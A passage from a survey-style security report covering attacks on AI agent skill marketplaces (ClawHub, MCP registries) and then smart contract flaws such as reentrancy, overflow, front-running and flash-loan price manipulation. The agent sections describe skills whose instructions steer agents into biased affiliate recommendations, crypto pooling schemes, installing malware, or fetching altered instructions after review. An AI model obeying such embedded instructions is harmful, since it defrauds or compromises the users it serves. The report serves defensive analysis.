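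These figures probably understate the amount of change. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a server's owner can rewrite the descriptions the model reads without leaving a trace there. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a user's review could be out of date the same day.

Kraishan also searched the servers' source code for poisoned descriptions and found none among 14,353 servers. This is somewhat reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It also matched patterns of words, so it would miss a disguised instruction. Li and Gao, using a different method on other registries, had found 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. Openly poisoned MCP servers appear to be rare in both surveys.

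### OpenClaw's first malware wave

Malicious skills were much more common. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, edit files and use their accounts. Most users get skills for it from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish. At the end of January 2026 ClawHub had no basic security checks, and Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that attackers published 386 malicious skills there in three days. Most were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, but the attackers hadn't hidden the harmful parts.

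VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) covers more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal checks files with many companies' antivirus engines, but for skills it had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the instructions and any scripts and summarise what they would do. VirusTotal classed hundreds of the skills as malicious. Some of the others it flagged only had careless flaws, such as passwords left in the code or more access than they needed. A single account had published 314 of the skills, about a tenth of the total, and all of them were malicious. The skills were not a random sample of the ClawHub marketplace, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all its skills were malicious.

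One of the 314 skills posed as a tool for Yahoo Finance. Its package contained almost no code, but its text listed downloading and running a program from elsewhere as a required setup step. No antivirus engine flagged the package, because the malware was in the separate program. On a Mac, that program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, a well-known type of malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and 16 engines detected it. Both the malware and the trick of getting someone to install it were old.

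ClawHub began scanning skills within days. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal's model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rechecked every active skill daily. OpenClaw's developers cautioned that a well-hidden prompt injection might still get through.

Some simpler attacks also got through. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available. Two used the same fake setup step as the February wave, but with new servers. Another included a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Researchers at another company had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

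The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The motive was the same as for the repackaged app, but here the user got biased advice. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that published them.

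### Scanners that disagree

By June 2026 ClawHub was using three scanners and a language model that weighed their results. The scanners were VirusTotal, a set of ClawHub's own rules for dangerous code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for skills that do more than described. OpenClaw published the outcome for 67,453 skills. It had expected the scanners to overlap heavily, but all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases.

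| | Skills flagged by VirusTotal | Skills flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 67,453 skills | 5,225 (7.8 percent) | 32,856 (48.7 percent) |
| Among the 206 that the language model judged malicious | 150 (72.8 percent) | 14 (6.8 percent) |

The scanner built for the new kind of risk flagged almost half of all skills but hardly any of the worst ones. OpenClaw attributes this to the scanners measuring different things, since many honest skills have broad powers and many malicious ones just deliver known malware. That is plausible, but the comparison favours VirusTotal, because the language model was given VirusTotal's results when it decided which skills were malicious. If the model missed skills whose only fault was a subtly harmful instruction, they would not be among the 206.

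The language model also marked 25,504 skills, or 38 percent, as suspicious. People may ignore warnings that are this common, as most did with Android's permission list.

Attackers have also adapted to reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 skills. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), from the same series, describes skills that change how an agent behaves in later sessions.

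### The version that passed review

Even a perfect scanner can check only the content it receives. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this with a harmless AI agent skill of its own. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents, a figure that comes from AIR, which sells security products. The skill directed agents to a web address for further instructions, and AIR replaced the content at that address after the review. Hoppe (2026), who traced the skill on GitHub, stresses in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the review and the agent's later use of the skill happen at different times.

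Criminals have used ordinary updates for the same purpose. They copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, which reports August 2026 research by Zenity Labs. One family of these copies, which combined app repackaging with a malicious update, had 1.7 million downloads.

The usual protection against a changed add-on is to pin it. The user's software records a fingerprint of the reviewed version and refuses anything that doesn't match. Invariant Labs recommended this for MCP in April 2025. But in September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that pinning didn't work in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot or Gemini's coding agent. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that these agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified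 that the files they received were that version. The marketplaces couldn't fix this, so users had to update their agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have required that check on every installation.

Pinning wouldn't have stopped AIR's earlier test skill. The skill never changed, and a fingerprint of the package doesn't cover text that the agent later fetches from the web. A reviewer could reject skills that load instructions from outside, but many legitimate skills need fresh data, and money-radar presented its list of products as fresh data.

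### What the marketplaces took from the app stores

By late 2026 the two best-documented marketplaces had copied the app stores to very different degrees. The official MCP registry is mainly an index, and its *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". ClawHub does much more. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes its main test as whether a skill's contents and required access match what a user would expect from its description.

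| App-store practice | Official MCP registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Leaves code scanning to others | Scanners and a language model assess each new version |
| Proof of who published it | Publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain | A card on each skill records its publisher and source |
| Removal | Maintainers take down malware and spam by hand | Staff can block downloads, remove listings and ban publishers |
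| Fixed versions | Nobody can alter a version's listing, but the server behind it can change | Each version gets its own verdict, but web content it loads can change |

The proof of identity has the same limit as Android's signatures. It shows that the owner of an account published a server, but that owner may be an impostor. In November 2026, Arghire reported a fake "Claude Code" extension on Cursor's marketplace that collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it (*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*).

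Impostors like this one are a recurring problem, much as they are on phones, but bad updates are a worse problem than on phones. A new version of a phone app goes through the store again, while the owner of a remote MCP server can change it at any time without review, as the owner of a website can. Browsers made this tolerable for websites by confining each site to its own origin, but a remote MCP server's descriptions can influence everything the agent does.

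Harmful descriptions are new by the standard used here, because they arise from a feature that phones lacked. They are related to prompt injection, which is well known, and so far they account for few of the documented attacks. Most malicious skills in the February wave needed only familiar malware and a gullible user or agent.

The marketplaces could not confine skills the way phones confine apps, because the operating system provides that protection. If a bad app got past Google's review, Android still kept it out of other apps' private files and withheld any permission the user hadn't granted. A skill that gets past ClawHub's review has whatever access the agent has. OpenClaw can run in a restricted environment, but the user has to set that up. Pirch and colleagues examined four such agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, and that none separated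 the part that controls file access from the part that processes input. A skill is therefore more like an Android advertising library than an app, because it runs inside a host and inherits its permissions.

Researchers proposed running those libraries in a separate process with its own permissions, and that would help here too. A calculator doesn't need to read files, so the software around the model could refuse to open any while the calculator is in use. Separate permissions would do less against money-radar, because it needed only to read a web page and give advice, as any honest financial skill does.

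## Old programming errors in smart contracts

Smart contracts are better separated from one another than an agent's skills are, because each contract has its own storage that no other contract can write to. But contracts routinely call each other's functions and many hold money, so a small mistake in one function can let a stranger take all the money a contract holds. Several of the most expensive mistakes were already known from older kinds of software.

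### How a contract holds and spends money

Ethereum has two types of account. A person uses a secret key to control a user account, and a program controls a contract account. Both have an address and a balance in ether. A contract account also has storage for its own records.

Suppose two customers each deposit 10 ether in a savings contract. Ethereum records that the contract has 20 ether, but not whose it is. The contract's code has to track each customer's balance in its storage, and if the code makes a mistake, there is no other record to correct it against.

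Using a contract takes four steps:

1. A user signs a transaction that names a contract, one of its functions and any values the function needs. The user can attach ether.
2. The computers on the network run the function. It can change the contract's storage, send ether and call functions in other contracts, which can make further calls.
3. Each instruction uses a set amount of gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. The user pays for the gas in ether and sets a limit in advance, so nobody can clog the network with a program that never ends.
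4. If the function finishes, the network saves all the changes. If it fails or runs out of gas, the network undoes them, but the user still pays for the gas.

Sending ether to a contract can also run code. *A Fly in the Ointment* (Soud, Liebel and Hamdaqa, 2022) explains that in Solidity, the most widely used language for Ethereum contracts, a contract can have a function that runs whenever ether arrives. A shop's contract might use this function to record a sale. But the contract's author can put any code in the function, including a call back to the paying contract while that contract's own function is still running.

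### Paying before updating the records

Alice and Mallory have each deposited 10 ether in a savings contract. Its withdrawal function checks the customer's recorded balance, pays out that amount and then sets the record to zero. Mallory's account is itself a contract, and its code calls the withdrawal function again when it receives a payment. Mallory's record still shows 10 ether at that point, so the savings contract pays her a second time, using Alice's deposit.

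| Step | Ether in the contract | Mallory's recorded balance |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory asks to withdraw, and the contract checks the record | 20 | 10 |
| The contract pays 10 ether, which starts Mallory's code | 10 | 10 |
| Mallory's code asks to withdraw again, and the contract checks the record | 10 | 10 |
| The contract pays another 10 ether | 0 | 10 |
| Both withdrawals finish, and each sets the record to zero | 0 | 0 |

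The contract still records 10 ether for Alice but has nothing left to pay her. This error is called reentrancy, because the second call enters the contract before the first has finished.

*Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (Abraham, Golan-Gueta and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example and states the rule it breaks, which is that the customers' recorded balances should add up to the ether in the contract. Mallory's code runs just after the first payment, when the contract has 10 ether but its records still add up to 20.

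The usual fix is for the contract to check the customer's balance, update it and only then send the money. The contract sets Mallory's recorded balance to zero before paying, so the balance is already zero when it handles the second request. If a payment to an honest customer fails, the contract can make the whole transaction fail, which restores the customer's balance.

A lock also works. The contract sets a flag when a withdrawal starts, refuses further calls while the flag is set, and clears it at the end.

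Another defence was to give the recipient's code too little gas to call back. Solidity has payment commands that pass on only a small fixed amount, and *Security Analysis Methods on Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (Praitheeshan, Pan and colleagues, 2019) recommended them. But this defence relied on gas prices, which the platform could change. In December 2019 Ethereum raised the price of some instructions, and some legitimate contracts could no longer receive payments made this way.

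### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to support. *A Concurrent Perspective on Smart Contracts* (Sergey and Hobor, 2017) reports that the fund had more than 18,000 investors and at its height held over 14 percent of all ether.

An investor who wanted to leave could split off into a new "child" fund and take a share of the ether. The function that did this also paid the investor any rewards due, and only afterwards set the investor's token balance to zero. The line that made the payment, commented "be nice, and get his rewards", came two lines before the one that cleared the balance.

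On 17 June 2016 an attacker started a split from a contract that responded to the reward payment by starting the split again. Each round moved more of the fund's ether into the attacker's child fund. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly 50 million dollars and close to a third of the fund. (Abraham and colleagues give the loss as 150 million dollars, which was about the value of the whole fund.)

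Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) called the flaw well known and cited an audit of Ethereum by the security firm Least Authority and a recent blog post by Peter Vessenes. On 12 June, five days before the theft, Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, published a post about the same flaw in a similar project. Tual assured readers that The DAO was not at risk, according to the security company WithSecure (2016).

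The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing ether from the child fund for about four weeks. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers known as Robin Hood used the same weakness to take ether out before other thieves could (Fortune, 2016). Ethereum's developers also proposed that the network refuse transactions from The DAO and its child funds, but they dropped the plan when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network.

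The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that old versions of the software reject. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that "no decision is the right one" and left the choice to the community. The fork took place on 20 July. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced that it had moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and volunteers' contracts to a recovery contract, where investors could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the share of miners on the new chain at roughly 85 percent. (Miners were the operators who added transactions to the chain.)

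The theft is still in Ethereum's record, though people often describe the DAO fork as rewriting history. The Ethereum Foundation's official specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, lists one change to the accounts, a transfer of ether from a list of addresses to the recovery contract. The fork returned the money but did not repair The DAO's code or change how contracts call each other.

Opponents of the fork objected that a blockchain's transactions were supposed to be final, even after a theft. Some kept running the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

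### Concurrency within a single transaction

Programmers have long known that the order of operations matters when several parts of a program run at once. Suppose two threads (parts of a program that share memory) each add 1 to a counter set to 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. The usual fix is a lock that lets one thread finish before the other starts.

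Sergey and Hobor argue that smart contracts can have the same kinds of errors as concurrent programs, even though locks seemed unnecessary because Ethereum runs transactions one after another and each either finishes or leaves no trace. They compare accounts that use a contract to threads that use an object in shared memory. When a contract calls another, it gives up control, much as a thread does when it pauses to let others run. In ordinary sequential code, two independent operations can run in either order. The DAO's programmers could easily have thought this about paying a reward and clearing a balance, but the order mattered because other code could run between the two.

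Their other example, a gambling game called BlockKing, fits the comparison very well. The game asked an outside service for a random number, which arrived in a later transaction. Other players could bet in the meantime, but the contract stored only the latest player's details. If several people bet in quick succession, the last one got all the chances to win that the others had paid for. This is the same error as the lost addition, and here real transactions ran between the request and the reply.

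The DAO attack fits the comparison with threading errors less well. Threads usually interfere by accident of timing, so an error may appear once in a thousand runs. The DAO's attacker chose exactly when the second call would run, inside one transaction that gives the same result each time anyone replays it. Abraham and colleagues therefore trace reentrancy to callbacks, which are calls back into an object that has not finished a task. Researchers who verify object-oriented programs had studied callbacks before Ethereum existed. In 2002 Leino and Nelson described a method in which each object carries a mark showing whether its data are consistent.

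A programmer who took the comparison with threads literally could choose the wrong lock. Java's standard lock keeps other threads out but lets the thread that already holds it enter again. If accounts are threads, the attacker's account would already have held the lock, so a copy of Java's lock would have let it back in. A contract needs a lock that refuses every second entry, even by the account that holds it. Sergey and Hobor warn against taking the analogy "verbatim" and say that gas and the handling of money have no direct counterpart in concurrency.

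Research on concurrency produced a good test for reentrancy. Abraham and colleagues adapted a rule from databases, under which a run with callbacks is harmless if the same operations could have produced the same result in some order without callbacks. They applied it to Ethereum's history from its launch to 30 March 2017. Of about 81 million executions, 128,670 contained callbacks and 3,315 failed the test. The check added less than 3.5 percent to the running time. Over a slightly longer period, they found only 10 failures that were legitimate uses of callbacks.

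The test therefore raises very few false alarms. There is less evidence on how many kinds of flaw it would catch, because all but 19 of those 3,315 failures involved The DAO's own contract. Ethereum never built such a check into the platform.

Compared with earlier callback and concurrency errors, reentrancy is worsened. The attacker controls the timing and gets the money directly.

### Numbers that wrap around

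A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space. The largest number that fits in 8 bits is 255, so 128 + 128 gives 0 instead of 256, like a car's mileage counter rolling over, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255. Solidity's standard whole number has 256 bits and can hold values of up to 78 digits. Legitimate payments never come close to that limit, but a caller can enter any value.

This error, integer overflow, was familiar to C programmers but less so to web developers, because ordinary numbers in JavaScript and Python don't wrap around like this.

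On 22 April 2018 an attacker exploited an integer overflow in BeautyChain, a token on Ethereum. A function for sending the same amount to several recipients multiplied the amount by the number of recipients, checked that the sender had enough tokens for the total, and credited each recipient. The attacker named two recipients and an amount so large that the total wrapped around to zero. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap around at 256, two payments of 128 would total 0, so a sender with no tokens could send 128 to each recipient. The actual recipients got far more tokens than were supposed to exist, and trading in the token stopped. Within days someone exploited a similar error in the SmartMesh token, where the sum of a payment and a fee overflowed, and several exchanges suspended deposits of Ethereum tokens.

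Thieves had also drained ether from Proof of Weak Hands Coin earlier that year. Praitheeshan and colleagues attribute the theft to a subtraction that went below zero and wrapped around.

A library called SafeMath already offered versions of addition, subtraction and multiplication that stopped the transaction when a result didn't fit. BeautyChain's programmers used it to update the balances, but for the multiplication in the same function they used the ordinary operator, which had no such check.

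Solidity 0.8, released in December 2020, made checked arithmetic the default. A sum too large for its integer type now makes the transaction fail. Programmers who want numbers to wrap around, usually to save gas, have to mark that code as "unchecked". This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because forgetting to check for overflow now causes a failed transaction instead of exposing the contract to theft.

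Overflow was a worse problem in early smart contracts than on the web. Solidity 0.8 eased it for new contracts by checking arithmetic by default, but this doesn't protect contracts compiled with older versions, and it doesn't cover every operation. Converting a number to a smaller type can still cut off its leading digits without an error. The language used on the Sui blockchain also checks ordinary arithmetic but not bit shifts, which move a number's digits to the left or right. In May 2025 thieves took about 223 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, by exploiting a mistake in a library's hand-written check for shifts.

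### Trusting the wrong sender

An Ethereum contract can check which account called it directly. It can also check which user account started the transaction, using what Solidity calls `tx.origin`. These accounts differ when another contract makes the direct call.

Suppose Alice keeps her ether in a wallet contract that pays out whenever her account started the transaction. She tries a game that runs on a stranger's contract. The game's contract calls her wallet with a request to pay the stranger, and the wallet pays because Alice started the transaction. If the wallet had checked its direct caller instead, it would have found the game's address and rejected the request.

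The wallet is a confused deputy, and the attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery. But the fix is simpler than adding tokens to a website's forms, because Ethereum already supplies the direct caller's address and the programmer only has to use it. The mistake can fairly be called recurring. Praitheeshan and colleagues include it in their survey but don't connect it with any major theft.

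Some developers also used the original sender to prevent reentrancy. They required it to match the direct caller, which ensured that no contract had made the call. Since an upgrade in May 2025, user accounts on Ethereum can run code too, so this check no longer gives the same protection.

Other contracts didn't check the sender at all, often by accident. In early Solidity, anyone could call a function unless its programmer had restricted it. The function that set up a new contract and recorded its owner had to share the contract's name. If a programmer misspelled that name or later renamed the contract, the set-up function became an ordinary one, and anyone could call it to become the owner. A set-up function left open to everyone also led to the Parity wallet losses of 2017. Since late 2018, the compiler has required programmers to state who may call each function and to mark the set-up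 function with the keyword `constructor`, but it can't check whether they have chosen correctly.

### How much of this was old

Praitheeshan and colleagues compared 16 flaws in Ethereum contracts with a well-known list of 19 types of flaw in conventional software. Nine of the 19 types matched flaws in Ethereum, including integer errors, race conditions, failure to handle errors and weak random numbers. For example, some gambling contracts used the time of a block as a random number, although the miner who produced the block could adjust it. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are also on the list but matched none of the Ethereum flaws, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that smart contracts made injection less of a problem.

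Some of the nine matches are weak. The survey puts contracts that a stranger can destroy under "improper file access", although contracts have no files. It counts a limit on nested calls as a buffer overflow, although no data spill into neighbouring memory. It lists reentrancy under "failing to store and protect data" in one table and under race conditions in another. Several of these pairs share a general description but not a root cause. The survey is good evidence that overflow and unhandled errors reappeared in smart contracts, but it can't establish what proportion of Ethereum's flaws were old.

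Soud and colleagues sorted 2,143 reported flaws by cause. Coding errors specific to the programming language were one of the two largest groups, though the proportions differed considerably between their two kinds of source, public databases and programmers' forums.

*VeriSolid* (Mavridou, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) attributes errors to a gap between how programmers assume a contract runs and how it does run, an explanation that covers both old and new errors. A programmer who understands race conditions won't look for one on a platform that appears to do one thing at a time. A week after The DAO theft, the Ethereum developer Péter Szilágyi conceded in *DAO Wars* (2016) that writing smart contracts took much more effort than the developers had expected.

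### Twenty-nine developers look for planted flaws

In *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested whether developers could find well-known errors in smart contracts. In the summer of 2021 they interviewed 29 Solidity developers, then gave each one up to 25 minutes to review a short token contract using any tools or websites they liked. Ten of the developers had less than a year of experience, and the rest had two to five years.

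Each contract contained two planted flaws. One had a reentrancy flaw and did not check whether a call had failed. The other had an integer overflow and a set-up function that anyone could call.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 8 of 15 (53 percent) |
| Open set-up function | 6 of 14 (43 percent) |
| Ignored failure of a call | 6 of 15 (40 percent) |
| Integer overflow | 4 of 14 (29 percent) |

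The experienced developers found 55 percent of the flaws in their contracts, and the beginners found 15 percent. Thirteen of the 29 developers found none. Only about 15 people had each flaw in their contracts, so the flaws could easily rank differently in a larger study, and a real review would last longer than 25 minutes. It is still striking that ten of 14 developers missed the overflow three years after the BeautyChain theft, since the faulty function has the same name and does the same calculation as BeautyChain's. Solidity 0.8 had been out for about half a year, so some of them may have stopped looking for overflows.

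Developers often missed flaws even when they had the right information. One searched for "Reentrancy", read a trusted example of a token contract, and concluded that nothing was seriously wrong. Several others ran security tools and still missed flaws. Six of the eight who found both flaws had formal training in writing contracts, while ten of the 13 who found nothing had relied on videos, forums and documentation.

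Of the interviewees, 83 percent did not name security as a top priority. Some had to release quickly, some had copied a popular project and assumed others had checked it, and some expected an auditor to find any problems. Each is a reasonable way to save effort, but together they can leave a contract that nobody has examined carefully. According to the study, an audit usually costs 30,000 to 40,000 dollars, so some companies put it off.

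### Leaving less to the programmer

Automatic scanners may help hurried reviewers, but a clean result doesn't show that a contract is safe. Sendner, Petzi and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Scanners for Ethereum Smart Contracts*, tested 17 scanners on 77,219 contracts with published source code, more than 4 million compiled ones, and two smaller sets in which people had confirmed the flaws. Among the 77,219 contracts, there was none in which all the tools found a reentrancy flaw. On the confirmed sets, the best score was 73 percent on a measure that reflects both missed flaws and false alarms. Changes to the Solidity compiler had caused some of the tools to make mistakes.

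Changes to the language have a clearer effect, because they reach programmers who have never heard of the flaw.

| Error | What current Solidity does | What the programmer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | Stops the transaction | Take care with "unchecked" code and conversions |
| Misnamed set-up function | Requires a special word for it | Restrict any set-up function that runs after publication |
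| Function left open by omission | Requires a statement of who may call it | Choose the right callers |
| Reentrancy | Nothing by default | Update before paying, or add a lock |
| Trusting the original sender | Warns against it in the documentation | Check the direct caller |

Mavridou and colleagues point out that safe coding patterns, such as updating a contract's records before paying, work only if each programmer remembers to follow them. With their tool, VeriSolid, the developer draws a contract as a set of states, and the tool generates the code. The generated code locks the contract before each action by moving it to a temporary state in which no function can run. This also blocks harmless callbacks, which the researchers consider a minor drawback given the added security. Figures from Abraham and colleagues partly support this view. Callbacks were common, with more than 155,000 in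 under three months of 2017, but hardly any honest contract needed one that would have failed Abraham and colleagues' test. However, a blanket lock would also have blocked many callbacks that would have passed it.

A protection built into a language can be faulty. Vyper, another language for Ethereum contracts, offered a lock against reentrancy, but in some compiler versions the lock didn't work across different functions. In July 2023 attackers exploited this flaw to take tens of millions of dollars from pools on the Curve exchange, even though the pools' programmers had added the lock correctly.

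## Attacks through transaction order and prices

The Curve thefts had an ordinary cause, a lock that didn't work. Other contracts have lost money even though their code ran as written, because an attacker changed something the code depended on, such as the order of transactions or the price of ether. These attacks exploit the smart contract flaws least likely to have been inherited from earlier software.

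### An exchange without a list of offers

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, and matches them. Many exchanges on Ethereum instead use a pool, a contract that holds two currencies and trades with anyone at a price it calculates from its reserves. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest type, in which the product of the two reserves must stay constant.

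For example, a pool might hold 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 dollars (in practice, tokens worth a dollar each). The product of the two amounts is 2 billion, and the quoted price is 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 dollars per ether. A customer then buys 500 ether, leaving 500 in the pool. To keep the product at 2 billion, the pool must hold 4,000,000 dollars, so the customer pays 2,000,000. The quoted price is then 4,000,000 ÷ 500 = 8,000 dollars per ether.

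Ether is still worth 2,000 dollars everywhere else. Normally other traders would soon sell ether to the pool until its quote came back down. This is called arbitrage, and pools depend on it to keep their prices realistic. A larger pool's quote would also have moved less. If the pool had held ten times as much of each currency, the same 2,000,000 dollars would have raised the quote only to 2,420.

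### Paying to go first

The order of trades affects what each customer pays. If two people each buy 100 ether from the original pool, the first pays about 222,000 dollars and the second about 278,000.

On an ordinary website, customers can't read each other's requests before the server handles them. On Ethereum, a signed transaction normally passes from computer to computer while it waits, and anyone running one of those computers can read it. Whoever builds the next block chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what order. In 2019 this was a miner, who usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. In a practice called front-running, a trader who saw a large purchase waiting could therefore offer a higher fee, buy first at the lower price and leave the other customer to pay more.

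In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied the bots that competed for such places. The blockchain doesn't record bids that a bot has replaced with higher ones, so the researchers collected them for nine months with modified Ethereum software on six computers around the world. They focused on transactions that bundled several trades and made a gain in every currency involved. If any trade in the bundle failed, the bot could cancel all of them and lose only the fee.

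In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. Two bots competed to sell to the buyer, a trade worth about 267 dollars. They sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds, though the winning bid went out within the first five seconds. The winner paid a fee of about 5 dollars.

Daian and colleagues counted 138,948 of these bundled trades, which brought in more than 6 million dollars in total. The trades appeared in 3.6 percent of the blocks examined, and in 6.3 percent of those from January 2019 onward. The most lucrative block contained a trade that brought in 101.6 ether, when the miner's standard reward for a block was 3 ether. An error in an exchange's pricing formula made this trade possible.

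The total is a lower bound on this kind of trading, since the study covered only some exchanges and left out more complicated strategies. But it doesn't measure what users lost to front-running, because many of the trades were the kind of arbitrage that pools need, and others profited from people's typing errors. People left comments on one bot's public page pleading for their money back, but the researchers couldn't verify the comments.

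The researchers were more worried about the blockchain itself. They introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the money a miner can make by manipulating transactions. If rearranging recent blocks pays more than adding new ones, miners have a reason to rewrite the record that every contract relies on. The researchers considered this a realistic threat to Ethereum at the time, although their preliminary checks found no sign that bots and miners were colluding. Their cost estimates assumed rented mining computers and no longer apply, because Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022. But whoever builds a block still chooses the order of its transactions.

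Here, too, security knowledge didn't transfer from one blockchain to another. Most payments in a Bitcoin block don't affect each other, so reordering them is rarely profitable. Daian and colleagues concluded that analyses of Bitcoin miners' incentives "fail to extend" to smart contracts, where one trade changes the price of the next.

Traders can limit their losses by setting a worst acceptable price, and the transaction fails if the pool can't meet it. A front-runner can still push the price up to that limit. For auctions and games, *Attack-Centric by Design* (Hedayatnia, Tavakkoli and colleagues, 2025) recommends sealed commitments. Each participant first publishes a scrambled version of their choice, tied to their own account, and reveals the choice later.

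Traders can also send transactions privately to block builders, so that bots watching the public network never see them, but the traders then have to trust whoever runs the private channel. Attackers can use the same channels to hide from defenders, and by April 2022 at least 18 attacks had gone through one called Flashbots.

### When a quote becomes a fact

A contract can't look up the price of ether on a website, so it needs an oracle, which is any source that supplies it with outside information. A lending contract, for example, must get the value of a borrower's collateral before it pays out a loan.

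If a lending contract uses the pool in the example as its oracle and reads the quote after the purchase of 500 ether, it will value each ether at 8,000 dollars and may lend far more than the collateral is worth. The pool looks convenient as an oracle because any contract can read its public quote without trusting a company to publish prices. Qin and colleagues explain that avoiding trusted outsiders was one of the aims of decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts.

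The calculation is correct, since the pool follows its formula and the lender reads the quoted price accurately. But the lender's programmers have assumed that nobody can afford to move that price, or that moving it would cost more than an attacker could gain. This assumption is about the market, so checking the contract's arithmetic won't reveal that it is false.

Forging a price is a different attack from moving the price in a trading pool. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who faked an oracle message so that a lending service valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The service accepted a message it should have rejected, like a program that accepts a bad certificate. When someone moves the pool's price, the lender receives an authentic number from the right source.

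### Borrowing millions for one transaction

Before flash loans existed, the cost of moving a quote provided some protection. Someone without 2,000,000 dollars couldn't buy the 500 ether, and couldn't borrow the money from ordinary DeFi lenders, which required collateral worth 125 to 150 percent of the loan.

A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction in which they receive it. Otherwise, the lending contract makes the whole transaction fail, which undoes the loan and everything the borrower did with it. Unless the contracts have bugs, the lender has no risk of default and can offer its entire pool to a stranger.

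By September 2020, the largest lender, Aave, had more than 1 billion dollars available and charged 0.09 percent. Borrowing 2 million dollars at that rate costs 1,800 dollars, plus the transaction fee. The borrower's wealth hardly matters, as long as the transaction produces enough to repay the loan.

Doing everything in one transaction also stops arbitrage traders from interfering with the attack. They would normally correct a distorted price, but they can't trade until the transaction is over. A contract that relied on them to keep the price accurate could therefore read the false price before they corrected it.

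Flash loans also have legitimate uses, mainly arbitrage and closing out bad debts. In July 2020, one trader borrowed about 2 million dollars, exchanged it twice at slightly different rates, and kept a profit of about 16,000 dollars.

Qin and colleagues analysed two cases from February 2020 that caused losses for lenders on a trading service called bZx. In the first, the trader made about 350,000 dollars. The contracts contained a check that would have stopped the trade but didn't invoke it properly, so part of the cause was an ordinary programming error. The second case fits the new pattern better. bZx took its prices from two exchanges, and after large trades there, it valued the trader's collateral at about two and a half times the market rate. The trader made about 635,000 dollars and paid a transaction fee of 119 dollars.

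*Survey on Quality Assurance of Smart Contracts* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls the 350,000-dollar case a reentrancy attack, which doesn't match Qin and colleagues' reconstruction. A developer who believed the survey might add a lock and leave the actual weakness in place.

Flash loans can also make older flaws more profitable. According to *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022), attackers used borrowed tokens to exploit a reentrancy flaw at Grim Finance and a flaw that let them claim rewards twice at Popsicle Finance. The paper lists seven attacks involving flash loans between October 2020 and April 2022, with total losses of 647 million dollars. That total is uncertain because it includes 200 million for PancakeBunny, where another study puts the attacker's profit at 45 million.

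One remedy is to use an average price over a longer period, such as half an hour. A flash loan lasts for only one transaction, so it can't keep the price inflated for that long. Someone with enough money of their own still could, especially in a small pool. The average also responds slowly to a real crash. Contracts can also combine prices from several outside suppliers, but then they depend on those suppliers.

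### How much these attacks account for

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) gives the lower figure for PancakeBunny. It covers 181 DeFi incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain, between April 2018 and April 2022. Losses totaled at least 3.24 billion dollars. Flaws in contract code contributed to 42 percent of the incidents, flaws in the design of the financial service to 40 percent, and supporting services and the people who ran them to 30 percent. Some incidents had more than one cause.

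They also counted how many academic papers dealt with each type of incident.

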